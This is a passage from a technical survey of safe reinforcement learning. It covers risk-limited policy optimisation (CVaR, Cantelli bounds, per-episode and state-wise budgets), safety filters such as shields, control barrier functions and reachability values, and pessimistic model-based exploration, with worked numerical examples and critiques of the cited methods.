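Moving from a 10% to a 1% threshold therefore requires about ten times as many episodes to keep the CVaR estimate equally precise. The Cantelli estimate does not lose precision this way if nearly every episode has some cost, because it uses the whole batch. Its advantage disappears when costs are rare, as with the erratic policy, where f is only 10%, the same as the threshold.

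The analysis also assumes that costs do not vary too widely among episodes with nonzero cost. No method can detect a catastrophe from its data before one has occurred. If one episode in 1,000 ends in disaster, 97% of batches of 30 episodes contain no disasters, and their mean and standard deviation look harmless.

### Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization

Tangri and Calliess built the Cantelli limit into an extension of CPO called Canary. For a budget d, each update has to satisfy two conditions:

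(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)² and μ ≤ d

The variance needs an estimate of the expected squared cost, which Canary splits into contributions from single steps. If an episode has cost y so far and the next step costs c, the square of the total rises by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

The first unsafe step in an episode therefore adds 1 to the square, the third adds 5 and the tenth adds 19. The algorithm includes y in the state so that a critic can predict these contributions.

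Canary first checks whether any policy in the trust region can bring the average cost within d. If none can, it takes CPO's recovery step. If the average limit can be met but the Cantelli condition cannot, it moves as close as possible to satisfying that condition. Otherwise it maximises reward subject to both. Tangri and Calliess extended CPO's worst-case bound to these updates, but the bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and their experiments did not discount costs.

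The experiments allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the budget and included 30 training runs per method. The table gives the average return over the second half of training, with the probability of exceeding the budget in brackets. CPO here uses the chance limit directly, and CVaR-CPO limits CVaR with a critic that predicts the distribution of future costs. IcyLake is a small grid where the agent must avoid icy tiles.

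| Task | PPO | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 1,321 (69.4%) | 203 (3.0%) | 123 (3.8%) | 81 (0.2%) |
| PointGoal | 69.0 (51.2%) | 12.1 (6.0%) | 6.4 (1.5%) | 4.0 (1.1%) |
| IcyLake | 1.00 (30.8%) | 0.96 (4.1%) | 0.93 (2.0%) | 0.67 (1.6%) |

Canary met the 2% threshold in all its runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of its runs on PointGoal and IcyLake. CVaR-CPO matched Canary on PointGoal, but met the threshold in only 53% of its runs on IcyLake and in none on EcoAnt.

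This reliability greatly reduced the return. Canary's return was 6% of unconstrained PPO's on both EcoAnt and PointGoal. Some of that loss is unavoidable under a strict limit, but on EcoAnt Canary also committed only a tenth of the violations it was allowed. In a separate test on IcyLake, violation rates settled at between a quarter and a half of the chosen threshold. A user who can accept a 2% violation rate might therefore get a better policy by setting the threshold at 5%, but would have to check the true rate afterwards, since the gap between the two differs between tasks.

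At the end of every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal, the policy slightly violated the Cantelli condition, which was the optimiser's target. The policies were still safe, but their safety margin came entirely from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality, which allows for more extreme cost distributions than theirs.

### Keeping every episode within a budget

Past costs do not affect which action is best under a limit on the average, but they do under a budget for each episode. A robot that has taken no unsafe steps can cut through a hazard, while one that has already taken 24 should go around. A policy whose only input is the robot's surroundings has to treat both cases the same way.

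Sauté RL, which Aivar Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. Once it falls below zero, the agent receives either no further reward or a penalty. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this modified task without a Lagrange multiplier.

Withholding reward once the budget runs out discourages the agent from exceeding the budget but doesn't always prevent it. If a shortcut has a 1% chance of exhausting the budget, the agent risks about 1% of its remaining reward, so it will take the shortcut if doing so raises the reward by more than 1%. A larger penalty discourages more of these risks, but no finite penalty rules out all of them.

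Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the expected excess over the budget:

E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ 0

The excess is never negative, so its average can be zero only if no episode's cost exceeds d. In theory, requiring a zero average enforces the budget almost surely. But a limit of zero breaks Slater's condition, and a multiplier that responds to the excess could rise but never fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance.

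Their method, UCP, modifies the off-policy algorithm SAC. Its critic predicts the whole distribution of future reward and cost, because the average cost is not enough to calculate the expected excess over the budget. If the remaining budget is 5 and the future cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the average cost of 5 does not exceed the budget, but the expected excess is 2.5. UCP draws a new budget between 0 and 30 for each training episode and learns a separate multiplier for each budget, so a user can choose the budget after training.

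Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained versions that limit the average cost instead of the excess, which isolates the effect of the stricter limit. The table shows results on CarGoal with a budget of 25, from five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The rows with a varied budget use UCP's training procedure, and the other rows use a fixed training budget of 25.

| Limit on | Budget in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
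|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| excess | fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| average | varied | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| excess | varied | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

With a fixed budget, limiting the excess reduced the return by 18% and nearly eliminated episodes over budget. Part of the improvement came from lower costs overall, since the average cost fell to 2.9 and most of the budget went unused. With a varied budget, the return fell by only 2%, but about one episode in eleven still exceeded a cost of 25. Neither version met the formula's requirement that the cost stay within budget with probability 1.

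How much reward the agent loses under stricter limits also depends on the task. CarGoal2 adds more obstacles, and the researchers set separate cost limits for hazards, contact with vases and moving vases. With all three limits at 15, the agent earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. With all three at zero, its reward fell to −0.33, which means it was effectively no longer doing the task, and it still incurred a total cost of 4.30.

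UCP earned more reward than Sauté RL and every other baseline on all 16 navigation tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that UCP's more elaborate critic contributes to this lead, so the comparison between versions of UCP is better evidence of the constraint's own effect.

Testing cannot confirm an almost-sure budget, because no finite number of episodes can show that the violation rate is zero. If 149 independent episodes contain no violation, a tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes without a violation.

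### Limits on single steps

A state-wise limit caps the highest cost of any step in the episode. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this maximum into a sum that trust-region methods can handle. Their algorithm, ASCPO, adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts only increases over it. If four steps cost 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the maximum of 0.9.

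An earlier method from the same group limited only the average of this maximum. ASCPO also takes its variance V into account and requires

E + kV ≤ w

where E is the average of the maximum, w is the limit for each step and k is a constant that the user chooses. By Cantelli's inequality, the maximum then stays within w with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. This makes k difficult to choose. A value of k that guarantees 95% when ψ is 0.04 guarantees only 83% when ψ is 0.01, and the user does not know ψ in advance.

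Zhao and colleagues give a proof that each ideal update satisfies the limit with the required probability, but the proof needs more work. Its error terms for undiscounted costs contain the factor H(1 − H), where H is the number of steps. This factor is negative for any episode longer than one step, so the terms shrink as the policy changes more, when they should grow. The practical algorithm, ASCPO, also replaces several worst-case terms with simpler ones. In simulated locomotion tasks, they found that ASCPO handled state-wise constraints much better than earlier methods, but this result does not depend on the proof and cannot confirm it.

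A Lagrangian method can also enforce state-wise limits, but a single multiplier penalises cost equally in every state. The resulting policy may be too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near a hazard. A neural network can instead output a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state. Earlier versions trained this network by gradient steps and oscillated badly, because raising the multiplier in one state also changes it in similar states that may be safe.

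Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more stable procedure, ALaM. It first calculates a target for each sampled state:

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) is the predicted future cost from that state and ρ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, ρ = 5 and F = 0.3, the target is 3.5. The network then learns to reproduce these targets by ordinary regression. ALaM also adds the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian to the policy's objective.

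Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. To prove this, they assume that the networks can represent every function exactly and that the return is concave in the policy. The second assumption fails even in the two-room corridor example.

In tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps each, ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. Ordinary Lagrangian training oscillated, both with a single multiplier and with a multiplier network. PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return. Keeping ALaM's squared penalty but training the network by gradient steps instead of by regression increased the oscillations, which supports the use of regression.

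The learned multipliers also changed with the robot's speed. When the robot moved faster, they were higher around obstacles, because it needed more room to brake, and lower inside obstacles, because it would leave sooner.

In these tests, ALaM allowed a predicted discounted cost of 0.1 from each state, rather than zero, to avoid overly cautious policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, this corresponds to a steady rate of about one unsafe step per 1,000, compared with 25 per 1,000 under the usual limit. The constraint is much stricter than a standard CMDP limit and applies from every state, but it is still a limit on an average.

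## Can unsafe actions be blocked before they are taken?

Training can make unsafe actions less likely, but a trained policy may still choose one. A safety filter checks each action just before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often rely on such external components for limits that must hold at every step.

A filter has to check further ahead than the next step. A car that is 5 metres from a wall and travelling at 10 m/s has not hit the wall, but ordinary brakes can no longer stop it in time. The filter therefore needs a model of how actions change the state, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

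### Shields computed from a formal model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter, called a shield, from a specification and an abstraction. The specification defines what must never happen. The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states that covers everything the real environment might do.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The specification expresses these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example,

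G(level > 0) and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

where G means "at every step" and each X moves one step into the future. The second formula requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps.

The algorithm turns both descriptions into a game. In each round the environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The algorithm removes every state from which the environment can force a violation. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are among the remaining states.

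The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, which would fill the tank from 94. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3.

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe choices. Both work with any learning algorithm from the first step of training, provided the abstraction covers the real behaviour. If a fault let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

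Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents never violated their specifications and usually learned faster. In the driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. A shield can therefore be much simpler than the policy it protects if someone can supply the few variables that matter for safety.

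### Shields that allow a small risk

In a random environment, every action may carry some danger. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to a chosen value p. They first calculate β(s), the lowest such probability that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

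β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) β(s′)

Applying this formula repeatedly from a starting guess of zero gives values that are too low until they converge, so the method uses an algorithm that also computes an upper bound.

The agent then carries a risk budget q, which starts at p. Whenever it acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of the new budgets may not exceed q, and no state may receive less than its β.

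Suppose the budget q is 5%, and an action leads to a corridor with probability 90% and to a ledge with probability 10%. If β is zero in the corridor and 30% on the ledge, the ledge uses up 3 of the 5 percentage points, so the corridor can receive a budget of up to 2.2%. If β were 60% on the ledge, the action would need a budget of 6%, so the agent could take it with a probability of at most 5/6 and would have to choose a risk-free action otherwise.

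Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy in the shielded problem, trained or not, keeps the risk within p. In their experiments, PPO with the shield stayed within the limit throughout training and earned much more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. One task was a version of *Pacman* with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a permitted risk of 1%. However, the shield had the exact transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, while the other two methods had to learn from experience, so the comparison mainly shows the value of knowing those probabilities.

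Later shields need less advance knowledge of the environment. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned critic to estimate risk, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, which may be poor early in training. Its theory also covers only deterministic environments. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates transition probabilities during training and updates the shield and the policy together, but the designer still has to know all the states and which transitions between them are possible.

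### Projecting an action onto a linear constraint

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for physical systems, where quantities such as temperature or distance change smoothly. Their safety layer predicts the value of such a quantity after an action a as

c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

where c(s) is the current value and a small neural network outputs g(s), the effect of each control. If the policy proposes the action μ and the limit is C, the layer solves

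minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + gᵀa ≤ C

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If at most one limit is active at a time, the solution has a closed form:

λ = max(0, (c + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg) and a = μ − λg

Suppose a data centre is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, and two controls raise the temperature by 3°C and 4°C per unit, so g = (3, 4). The proposed action (1, 0.5) would raise the temperature to 29°C. The formula gives λ = 4/25 = 0.16 and changes the action to (0.52, −0.14), which brings the temperature to exactly 25°C. λ is a Lagrange multiplier for a single action, and the layer recalculates it at every step.

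Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They then used the safety layer in four tasks where a ball or a spaceship had to reach targets without touching the boundaries, and counted no violations in any of the ten runs per task. Penalties for approaching the boundaries did not prevent violations at any of the six distances tested. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the safety layer.

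The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it cannot account for momentum. Dalal and colleagues compensated by setting the limit inside the real boundary, by 0.1 for the ball in a region of width 1. The designer must choose this margin, and the closed-form solution does not guarantee that it is wide enough. More accurate predictions also do not always make the layer safer. When the training data came from episodes that repeated a single random action, the predictions were more accurate but the safety layer performed worse.

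### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can include the braking distance in the constraint itself. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero in every safe state. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that in each of these states some available control u satisfies a condition whose simplest form is

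ḣ(s,u) ≥ −αh(s)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves it. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) notes, the same guarantee holds if a suitable increasing function of h replaces αh.

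For many machines, ḣ is linear in the control. The filter can then find the permitted control closest to the policy's choice by solving another small quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(s,u) ≥ −αh(s)

Consider a car at a distance of d metres from a wall, with speed v and brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over:

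h = d − v²/10

If the car accelerates at u, then ḣ = −v − vu/5. With α = 0.5, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2.5h/v − 5

The table applies this rule at a speed of 10 m/s, where the braking distance is 10 metres.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 | +5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter allows it at 50 metres but replaces it with braking at 2.5 m/s² at 20 metres. The rule never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, because h is never negative in the safe set.

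Finding a function with this property is the hard part. If the designer had used the distance, h = d, then ḣ would be −v. This does not include acceleration, so the condition would not determine how hard the filter should brake. Ames and colleagues give a construction for such cases, but it assumes unlimited control, and they left the case of limited control as an open question.

Suppose the designer requires the speed in m/s never to exceed the distance in metres, so h = d − v. At 10 metres and 10 m/s, the car must then brake at 10 m/s² to satisfy the condition. This exceeds the car's limits, so the quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking would just stop the car in time. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for such conflicts. For systems with linear dynamics and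 linear safety limits, linear programs can certify regions where the filter always has a solution.

A filter can also stop an agent from completing its task. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a goal directly behind a round pillar. The smallest safe correction slows the robot without turning it, so it can come to rest in front of the pillar and stay there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and the endless cycles a filter can create.

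### When the model is wrong

If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car in the last row of the table hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, even though the filter applies the brakes fully.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, reduce this risk by learning the model's errors. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function together with its uncertainty, predicts how far the real motion will differ from the model. The filter then requires

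predicted h − safety margin ≥ (1 − η)h

where η, between 0 and 1, plays the role of α for discrete time steps. The margin grows with the uncertainty, and two standard deviations correspond to about 95% confidence. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter chooses the one that violates it least.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%, but it never left the safe region during learning. In a second test, an agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line. There were no safety violations with the filter, while almost all trials without it had collisions.

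The pendulum is an easy test because it has only two state variables and, at the edge of the safe region, its motor can accelerate it more than three times as strongly as gravity does. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume a safe set in which the controller can always keep the system, and that such a set is hard to compute.

### Reachability values

A reachability value identifies the states from which the agent can still avoid a violation. Let ℓ(s) be the size of the violation in state s, or zero if there is none. If the environment is deterministic, the smallest possible value of the worst future violation is

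V(s) = max( ℓ(s), min over a of V(s′) )

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The agent can remain safe from s if V(s) = 0. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the states without a current violation the safe set, and those from which a policy never reaches one its feasible set. The car at 5 metres and 10 m/s is in the safe set, but not in the feasible set of any policy.

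For the car, V is zero exactly when h = d − v²/10 is at least zero. A reachability filter can leave the policy's actions unchanged until the car reaches this boundary, then brake fully. The barrier filter already blocks acceleration at 30 metres. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two approaches.

The classical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, finds the largest possible feasible set, but it needs a known model and calculates V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the car, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 points, and a machine with six needs a trillion.

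In random environments, Ganai and colleagues replace V with the probability of a future violation, which a neural network learns from experience. They use this probability to guide training, not to filter actions. Where the agent can avoid violations, the policy maximises reward without incurring any cost, and elsewhere it minimises cost. They report few or no violations in their simulated tasks, but they prove only that training converges to a locally optimal policy, not that the agent is safe during training.

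### Learned filters

For complex robots, a learned safety critic often replaces an exact model. A switching filter lets the policy act until the critic's safety estimate falls below a threshold, then switches to a backup policy. Other shields simulate the future in a learned model of the environment. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends this approach to continuous states and actions.

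Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) object in *EigenSafe* that learned barrier and reachability values do not correspond to probabilities of staying safe, which makes thresholds hard to interpret. The probability of staying safe forever is no more useful. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its probability of surviving is 37% over 1,000 steps and 0.005% over 10,000. Over unlimited time the probability is zero from every starting state, so it cannot show which states are safer.

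EigenSafe uses an approximation for long periods:

P(safe for t steps from s) ≈ k · φ(s) · γᵗ

Here k is a constant, and γ measures how safe the policy is overall (it is not a discount factor). If the function φ is twice as high in one state as in another, the robot is about twice as likely to survive any long period starting from the first state. The algorithm learns γ and φ from recorded trajectories, without a model of the robot.

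When used as a filter, EigenSafe scores several actions the policy might take and applies only one that scores as safe enough. Jang and colleagues report that this made a real robot arm safer in a food preparation task. In simulated reinforcement learning tasks, however, return and safety were only comparable to those of other recent methods. The filter cannot help if every candidate action is dangerous, and errors in the learned values weaken its protection.

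### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

A policy trained with a filter that blocks unsafe actions may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to train with a post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe actions after the agent proposes them. The agent can credit its unsafe proposal with the reward the replacement earned, but then it has no reason to stop making such proposals. It can instead penalize the proposal and learn to avoid that action, but the final policy may still contain other unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay active after training.

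Cheng and colleagues point out a related problem. The algorithm improves the policy that proposes actions, but the filter changes those actions before the agent takes them. They therefore train a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and add its output to the policy's action. In the pendulum task, the filter no longer had to intervene by the end of training.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, penalise interventions so that the policy becomes safe without the filter. This is useful if the filter needs resources available only during training, such as large amounts of computation. Their method, SAILR, requires a backup policy that is safe from the starting state and an estimate of how likely that policy is to fail. The backup policy takes over if taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy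 would raise the risk of failure by more than a threshold, compared with following the backup policy immediately. In the training data, the episode ends at that point with a reward of −1.

If training comes within ε of the best return in this modified task, the policy's probability of failure without the filter is at most

backup policy's probability of failure + ε

and its return falls short of the best safe policy's by at most

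2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where γ is the discount factor and P is the probability that the filter would interrupt the best safe policy.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100. If the filter would interrupt the best policy 1% of the time, it lowers return by at most 2, but at 50% the bound reaches 100 and is uninformative. The safety guarantee requires a smaller error, because ε = 0.05 is tiny on a scale of 100 but allows an additional 5 percentage points of risk. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods, and that the final policies could run safely without the filter.

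### Filters and Lagrangian training

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared a safety layer, a method with a separate recovery policy and Lagrangian methods on six tasks with a target of zero cost. They argue that Lagrangian training rarely reaches zero cost because it only discourages violations. Recovery policies can conflict with the task policy and leave the agent stuck near the boundary of the safe region. A safety layer finds the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, which may not be the best one, so a car approaching an obstacle may brake when it should steer around it.

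Unrolling Safety Layer combines training with filtering. It trains the policy with a penalty like P3O's, then adjusts each action in up to 20 small steps if a critic predicts too much future cost. Its developers report that it learned low-risk policies better than the other methods.

The experiments gave every method a cost signal of 0 or 1, which puts the safety layer at a disadvantage because it relies on smooth measurements to predict violations.

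## How can an agent learn what is unsafe without causing the harm?

In the conclusion of the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms learning only from fresh data, such as PPO-Lagrangian, must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A replay buffer lets the agent reuse data from a past accident instead of repeating it, but the buffer starts empty, so the first accidents still have to happen.

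To avoid causing harm while it learns, an agent needs information that it did not gather by trial and error. This information can come from a model of the environment, a cautious policy, a simulator or a record of earlier behaviour. Before learning begins, the policy must be safe, or the model, simulator or record must be accurate.

### Pessimism about an uncertain model

A model-based algorithm learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, so it can simulate a policy before the agent tries it. The predictions are least reliable where the agent has no data, and that includes the hazards it has avoided. A pessimistic planner therefore keeps a set F of models that all fit the data, and accepts a policy π only if

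max over f in F of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where J_c(π, f) is the expected cost return that model f predicts for π. If the true dynamics belong to F, the true cost cannot exceed this maximum.

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 25, and three models fit its data equally well.

| Model | Predicted cost of the detour | Predicted cost of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 |
| B | 15 | 19 |
| C | 18 | 36 |
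| Average | 15 | 23 |

A pessimistic planner rejects the shortcut because of model C and takes the detour, whereas a planner that used the average prediction would take the shortcut. If the wheels grip better on the detour than model C predicts, the new data rule out model C. The worst remaining prediction for the shortcut is then 19, so the robot may use it. The robot has learned that the shortcut is safe without taking it, but only because one plan, the detour, passed the test at the beginning.

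### Gaussian processes and the growing safe set

Cheng and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn a model's errors, but a Gaussian process can also define the set of plausible models. These are the functions that stay within μ ± βσ, where μ is the estimate at each point, σ is its standard deviation, and β sets the confidence level. The standard deviation is smaller near the data.

Early methods applied this idea directly to the settings of a controller. Suppose a gain of 1.0 has a measured cost of 10, and an engineer knows that the cost changes by at most 50 per unit of gain. With a limit of 25, every gain from 0.7 to 1.3 must be safe, so the agent can try 1.3. If it measures a cost of 12 there, it can then try gains up to 1.56. According to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), such methods have learned safely and with little data on real systems, but only for policies with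 a few parameters. A PointGoal policy network has tens of thousands of parameters.

ActSafe models the dynamics instead of the policy's parameters. It first ignores the task reward and, from the set of policies it can already show to be safe, runs the one whose trajectories pass through the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain, because data from those states enlarge the set fastest. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe. The delivery robot, for example, might always drive a part of the detour that reveals nothing about grip.

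A proof by As and colleagues shows that every policy in this process meets the limit with high probability. It assumes smooth dynamics of bounded complexity and at least one safe initial policy, which might come from a simulator or from demonstrations. For high-dimensional tasks, including control from camera images, the researchers replace the Gaussian process with neural networks. They report significantly fewer violations than other methods on these tasks, but don't claim to eliminate them.

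### Planning inside a world model

A world model is a neural network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state, the reward and the cost will change. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses one to plan under a cost limit, with either camera images or sensor readings as input.

At every step, SafeDreamer samples many short sequences of actions and simulates each in the world model. It scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a full episode and compares the result with the cost limit. For example, if a sequence of 15 actions has a predicted cost of 0.6, an episode of 1,000 steps at that rate would cost 40, so the sequence fails a limit of 25. When too few sequences pass, the planner keeps those with the lowest cost. Otherwise it keeps the passing sequences with the highest reward or, in another version, the highest reward minus λ times the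 cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept and repeats the process several times, before carrying out only the first action of the result.

Planning at every step is slow, so a third version uses the world model only for training. It trains an ordinary policy on simulated stretches of 15 steps, with an augmented Lagrangian penalty on cost.

Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer achieves nearly zero cost on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. However, it requires no safe policy at the start and does not check its plans against a set of plausible models. The method reduces the amount of harmful experience, but the agent still has to run into hazards early on because the network can learn to predict a cost only from data in which that cost occurs.

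### Checking a sample of models

The set of plausible models is usually infinite, so a planner cannot calculate the worst case exactly. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a finite sample instead. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M models from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode it trims them to the range that the data still allow. A policy π must satisfy

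J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

where the margin Δ covers the difference between the true dynamics and the closest sample.

SBSRL also uses a constraint to make the agent explore, requiring each policy to pass through states with at least a set amount of model uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy can meet the constraint, the agent has little left to learn and exploration ends.

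Vignola and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy meets the cost limit throughout learning. The theorem assumes that some policy is safe, with room to spare, under every model that is plausible at the start. It also needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, δ is the accepted probability that no sample is close enough, and B bounds how far the true dynamics can depart from the initial model. The term φ is at least zero and grows as the samples have to be more accurate. For a pole balanced on a cart, n is 4. With B = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 8,900 models even if φ is zero.

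The margin makes this worse because it grows with the square of the episode length. Over 100 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1, keeping the margin to 1 requires a sampled model that matches the true dynamics to within 0.000005. Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative, and they used 30 models. Their main experiments also drew each transition separately instead of following complete models, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover.

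Even so, pessimism clearly reduced violations. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode of five runs each on a pendulum task and a cart-pole task. The same algorithm exceeded the limit on both tasks when it checked only the average model. In a comparison of sampling methods, one that drew new complete models after each episode exceeded the cart-pole limit of 1.5 by an average of 0.025 at worst. The reported mean and standard deviation are consistent with only one of the five runs exceeding the limit.

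The computing time of Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of data points, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version with an ensemble of five neural networks. They state that the theorems do not apply to this version. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that permitted light contact. Before learning online, the networks trained on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

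### Starting from a cautious policy

Often someone already has a policy that is safe but slow. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy, called the prior, both as a backup and as a starting point for learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, repeats four steps:

1. The new policy proposes an action. The algorithm estimates the future cost of taking that action and then following the prior, and adds the cost that the episode has already accumulated. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the prior chooses the action.
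2. The data from the episode update an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the dynamics, rewards and costs.
3. The algorithm recalculates the pessimistic cost estimates with the updated ensemble.
4. The new policy trains inside the learned model, where it can make mistakes harmlessly. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over.

The cost estimate in the first step is pessimistic because it adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step. Suppose the limit is 25 and the episode has cost 10 so far. The predicted future cost of an action is 8, the total uncertainty is 4 and λ is 2. The estimate is 10 + 8 + 2 × 4 = 26, which is over the limit, so the prior takes over. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 1, the estimate falls to 20 and the agent may take the action.

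When a simulated episode ends early, the new policy receives a cautious estimate of the return that the prior would have earned from that point. If the prior would earn 6 and a safe alternative earns 9, the policy learns to choose the alternative and avoid the handover. In SAILR, the earlier method that penalises interventions, this final reward is instead a setting to tune. SOOPER also adds a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while it learns the task and does not need ActSafe's separate first stage.

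Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bounded the regret, which is the reward lost during learning. Both results assume Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with known bounds, and a prior policy that meets the limit under every model plausible at the start. The proof requires a very large λ. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and β = 2, λ would be about 5,900 for costs of at most 1 per step. A total uncertainty of 0.005 would then add about 30 to the cost estimate and trigger a switch to the prior policy. In practice λ is tuned. In the cart-pole task, raising it made compliance more reliable but reduced returns.

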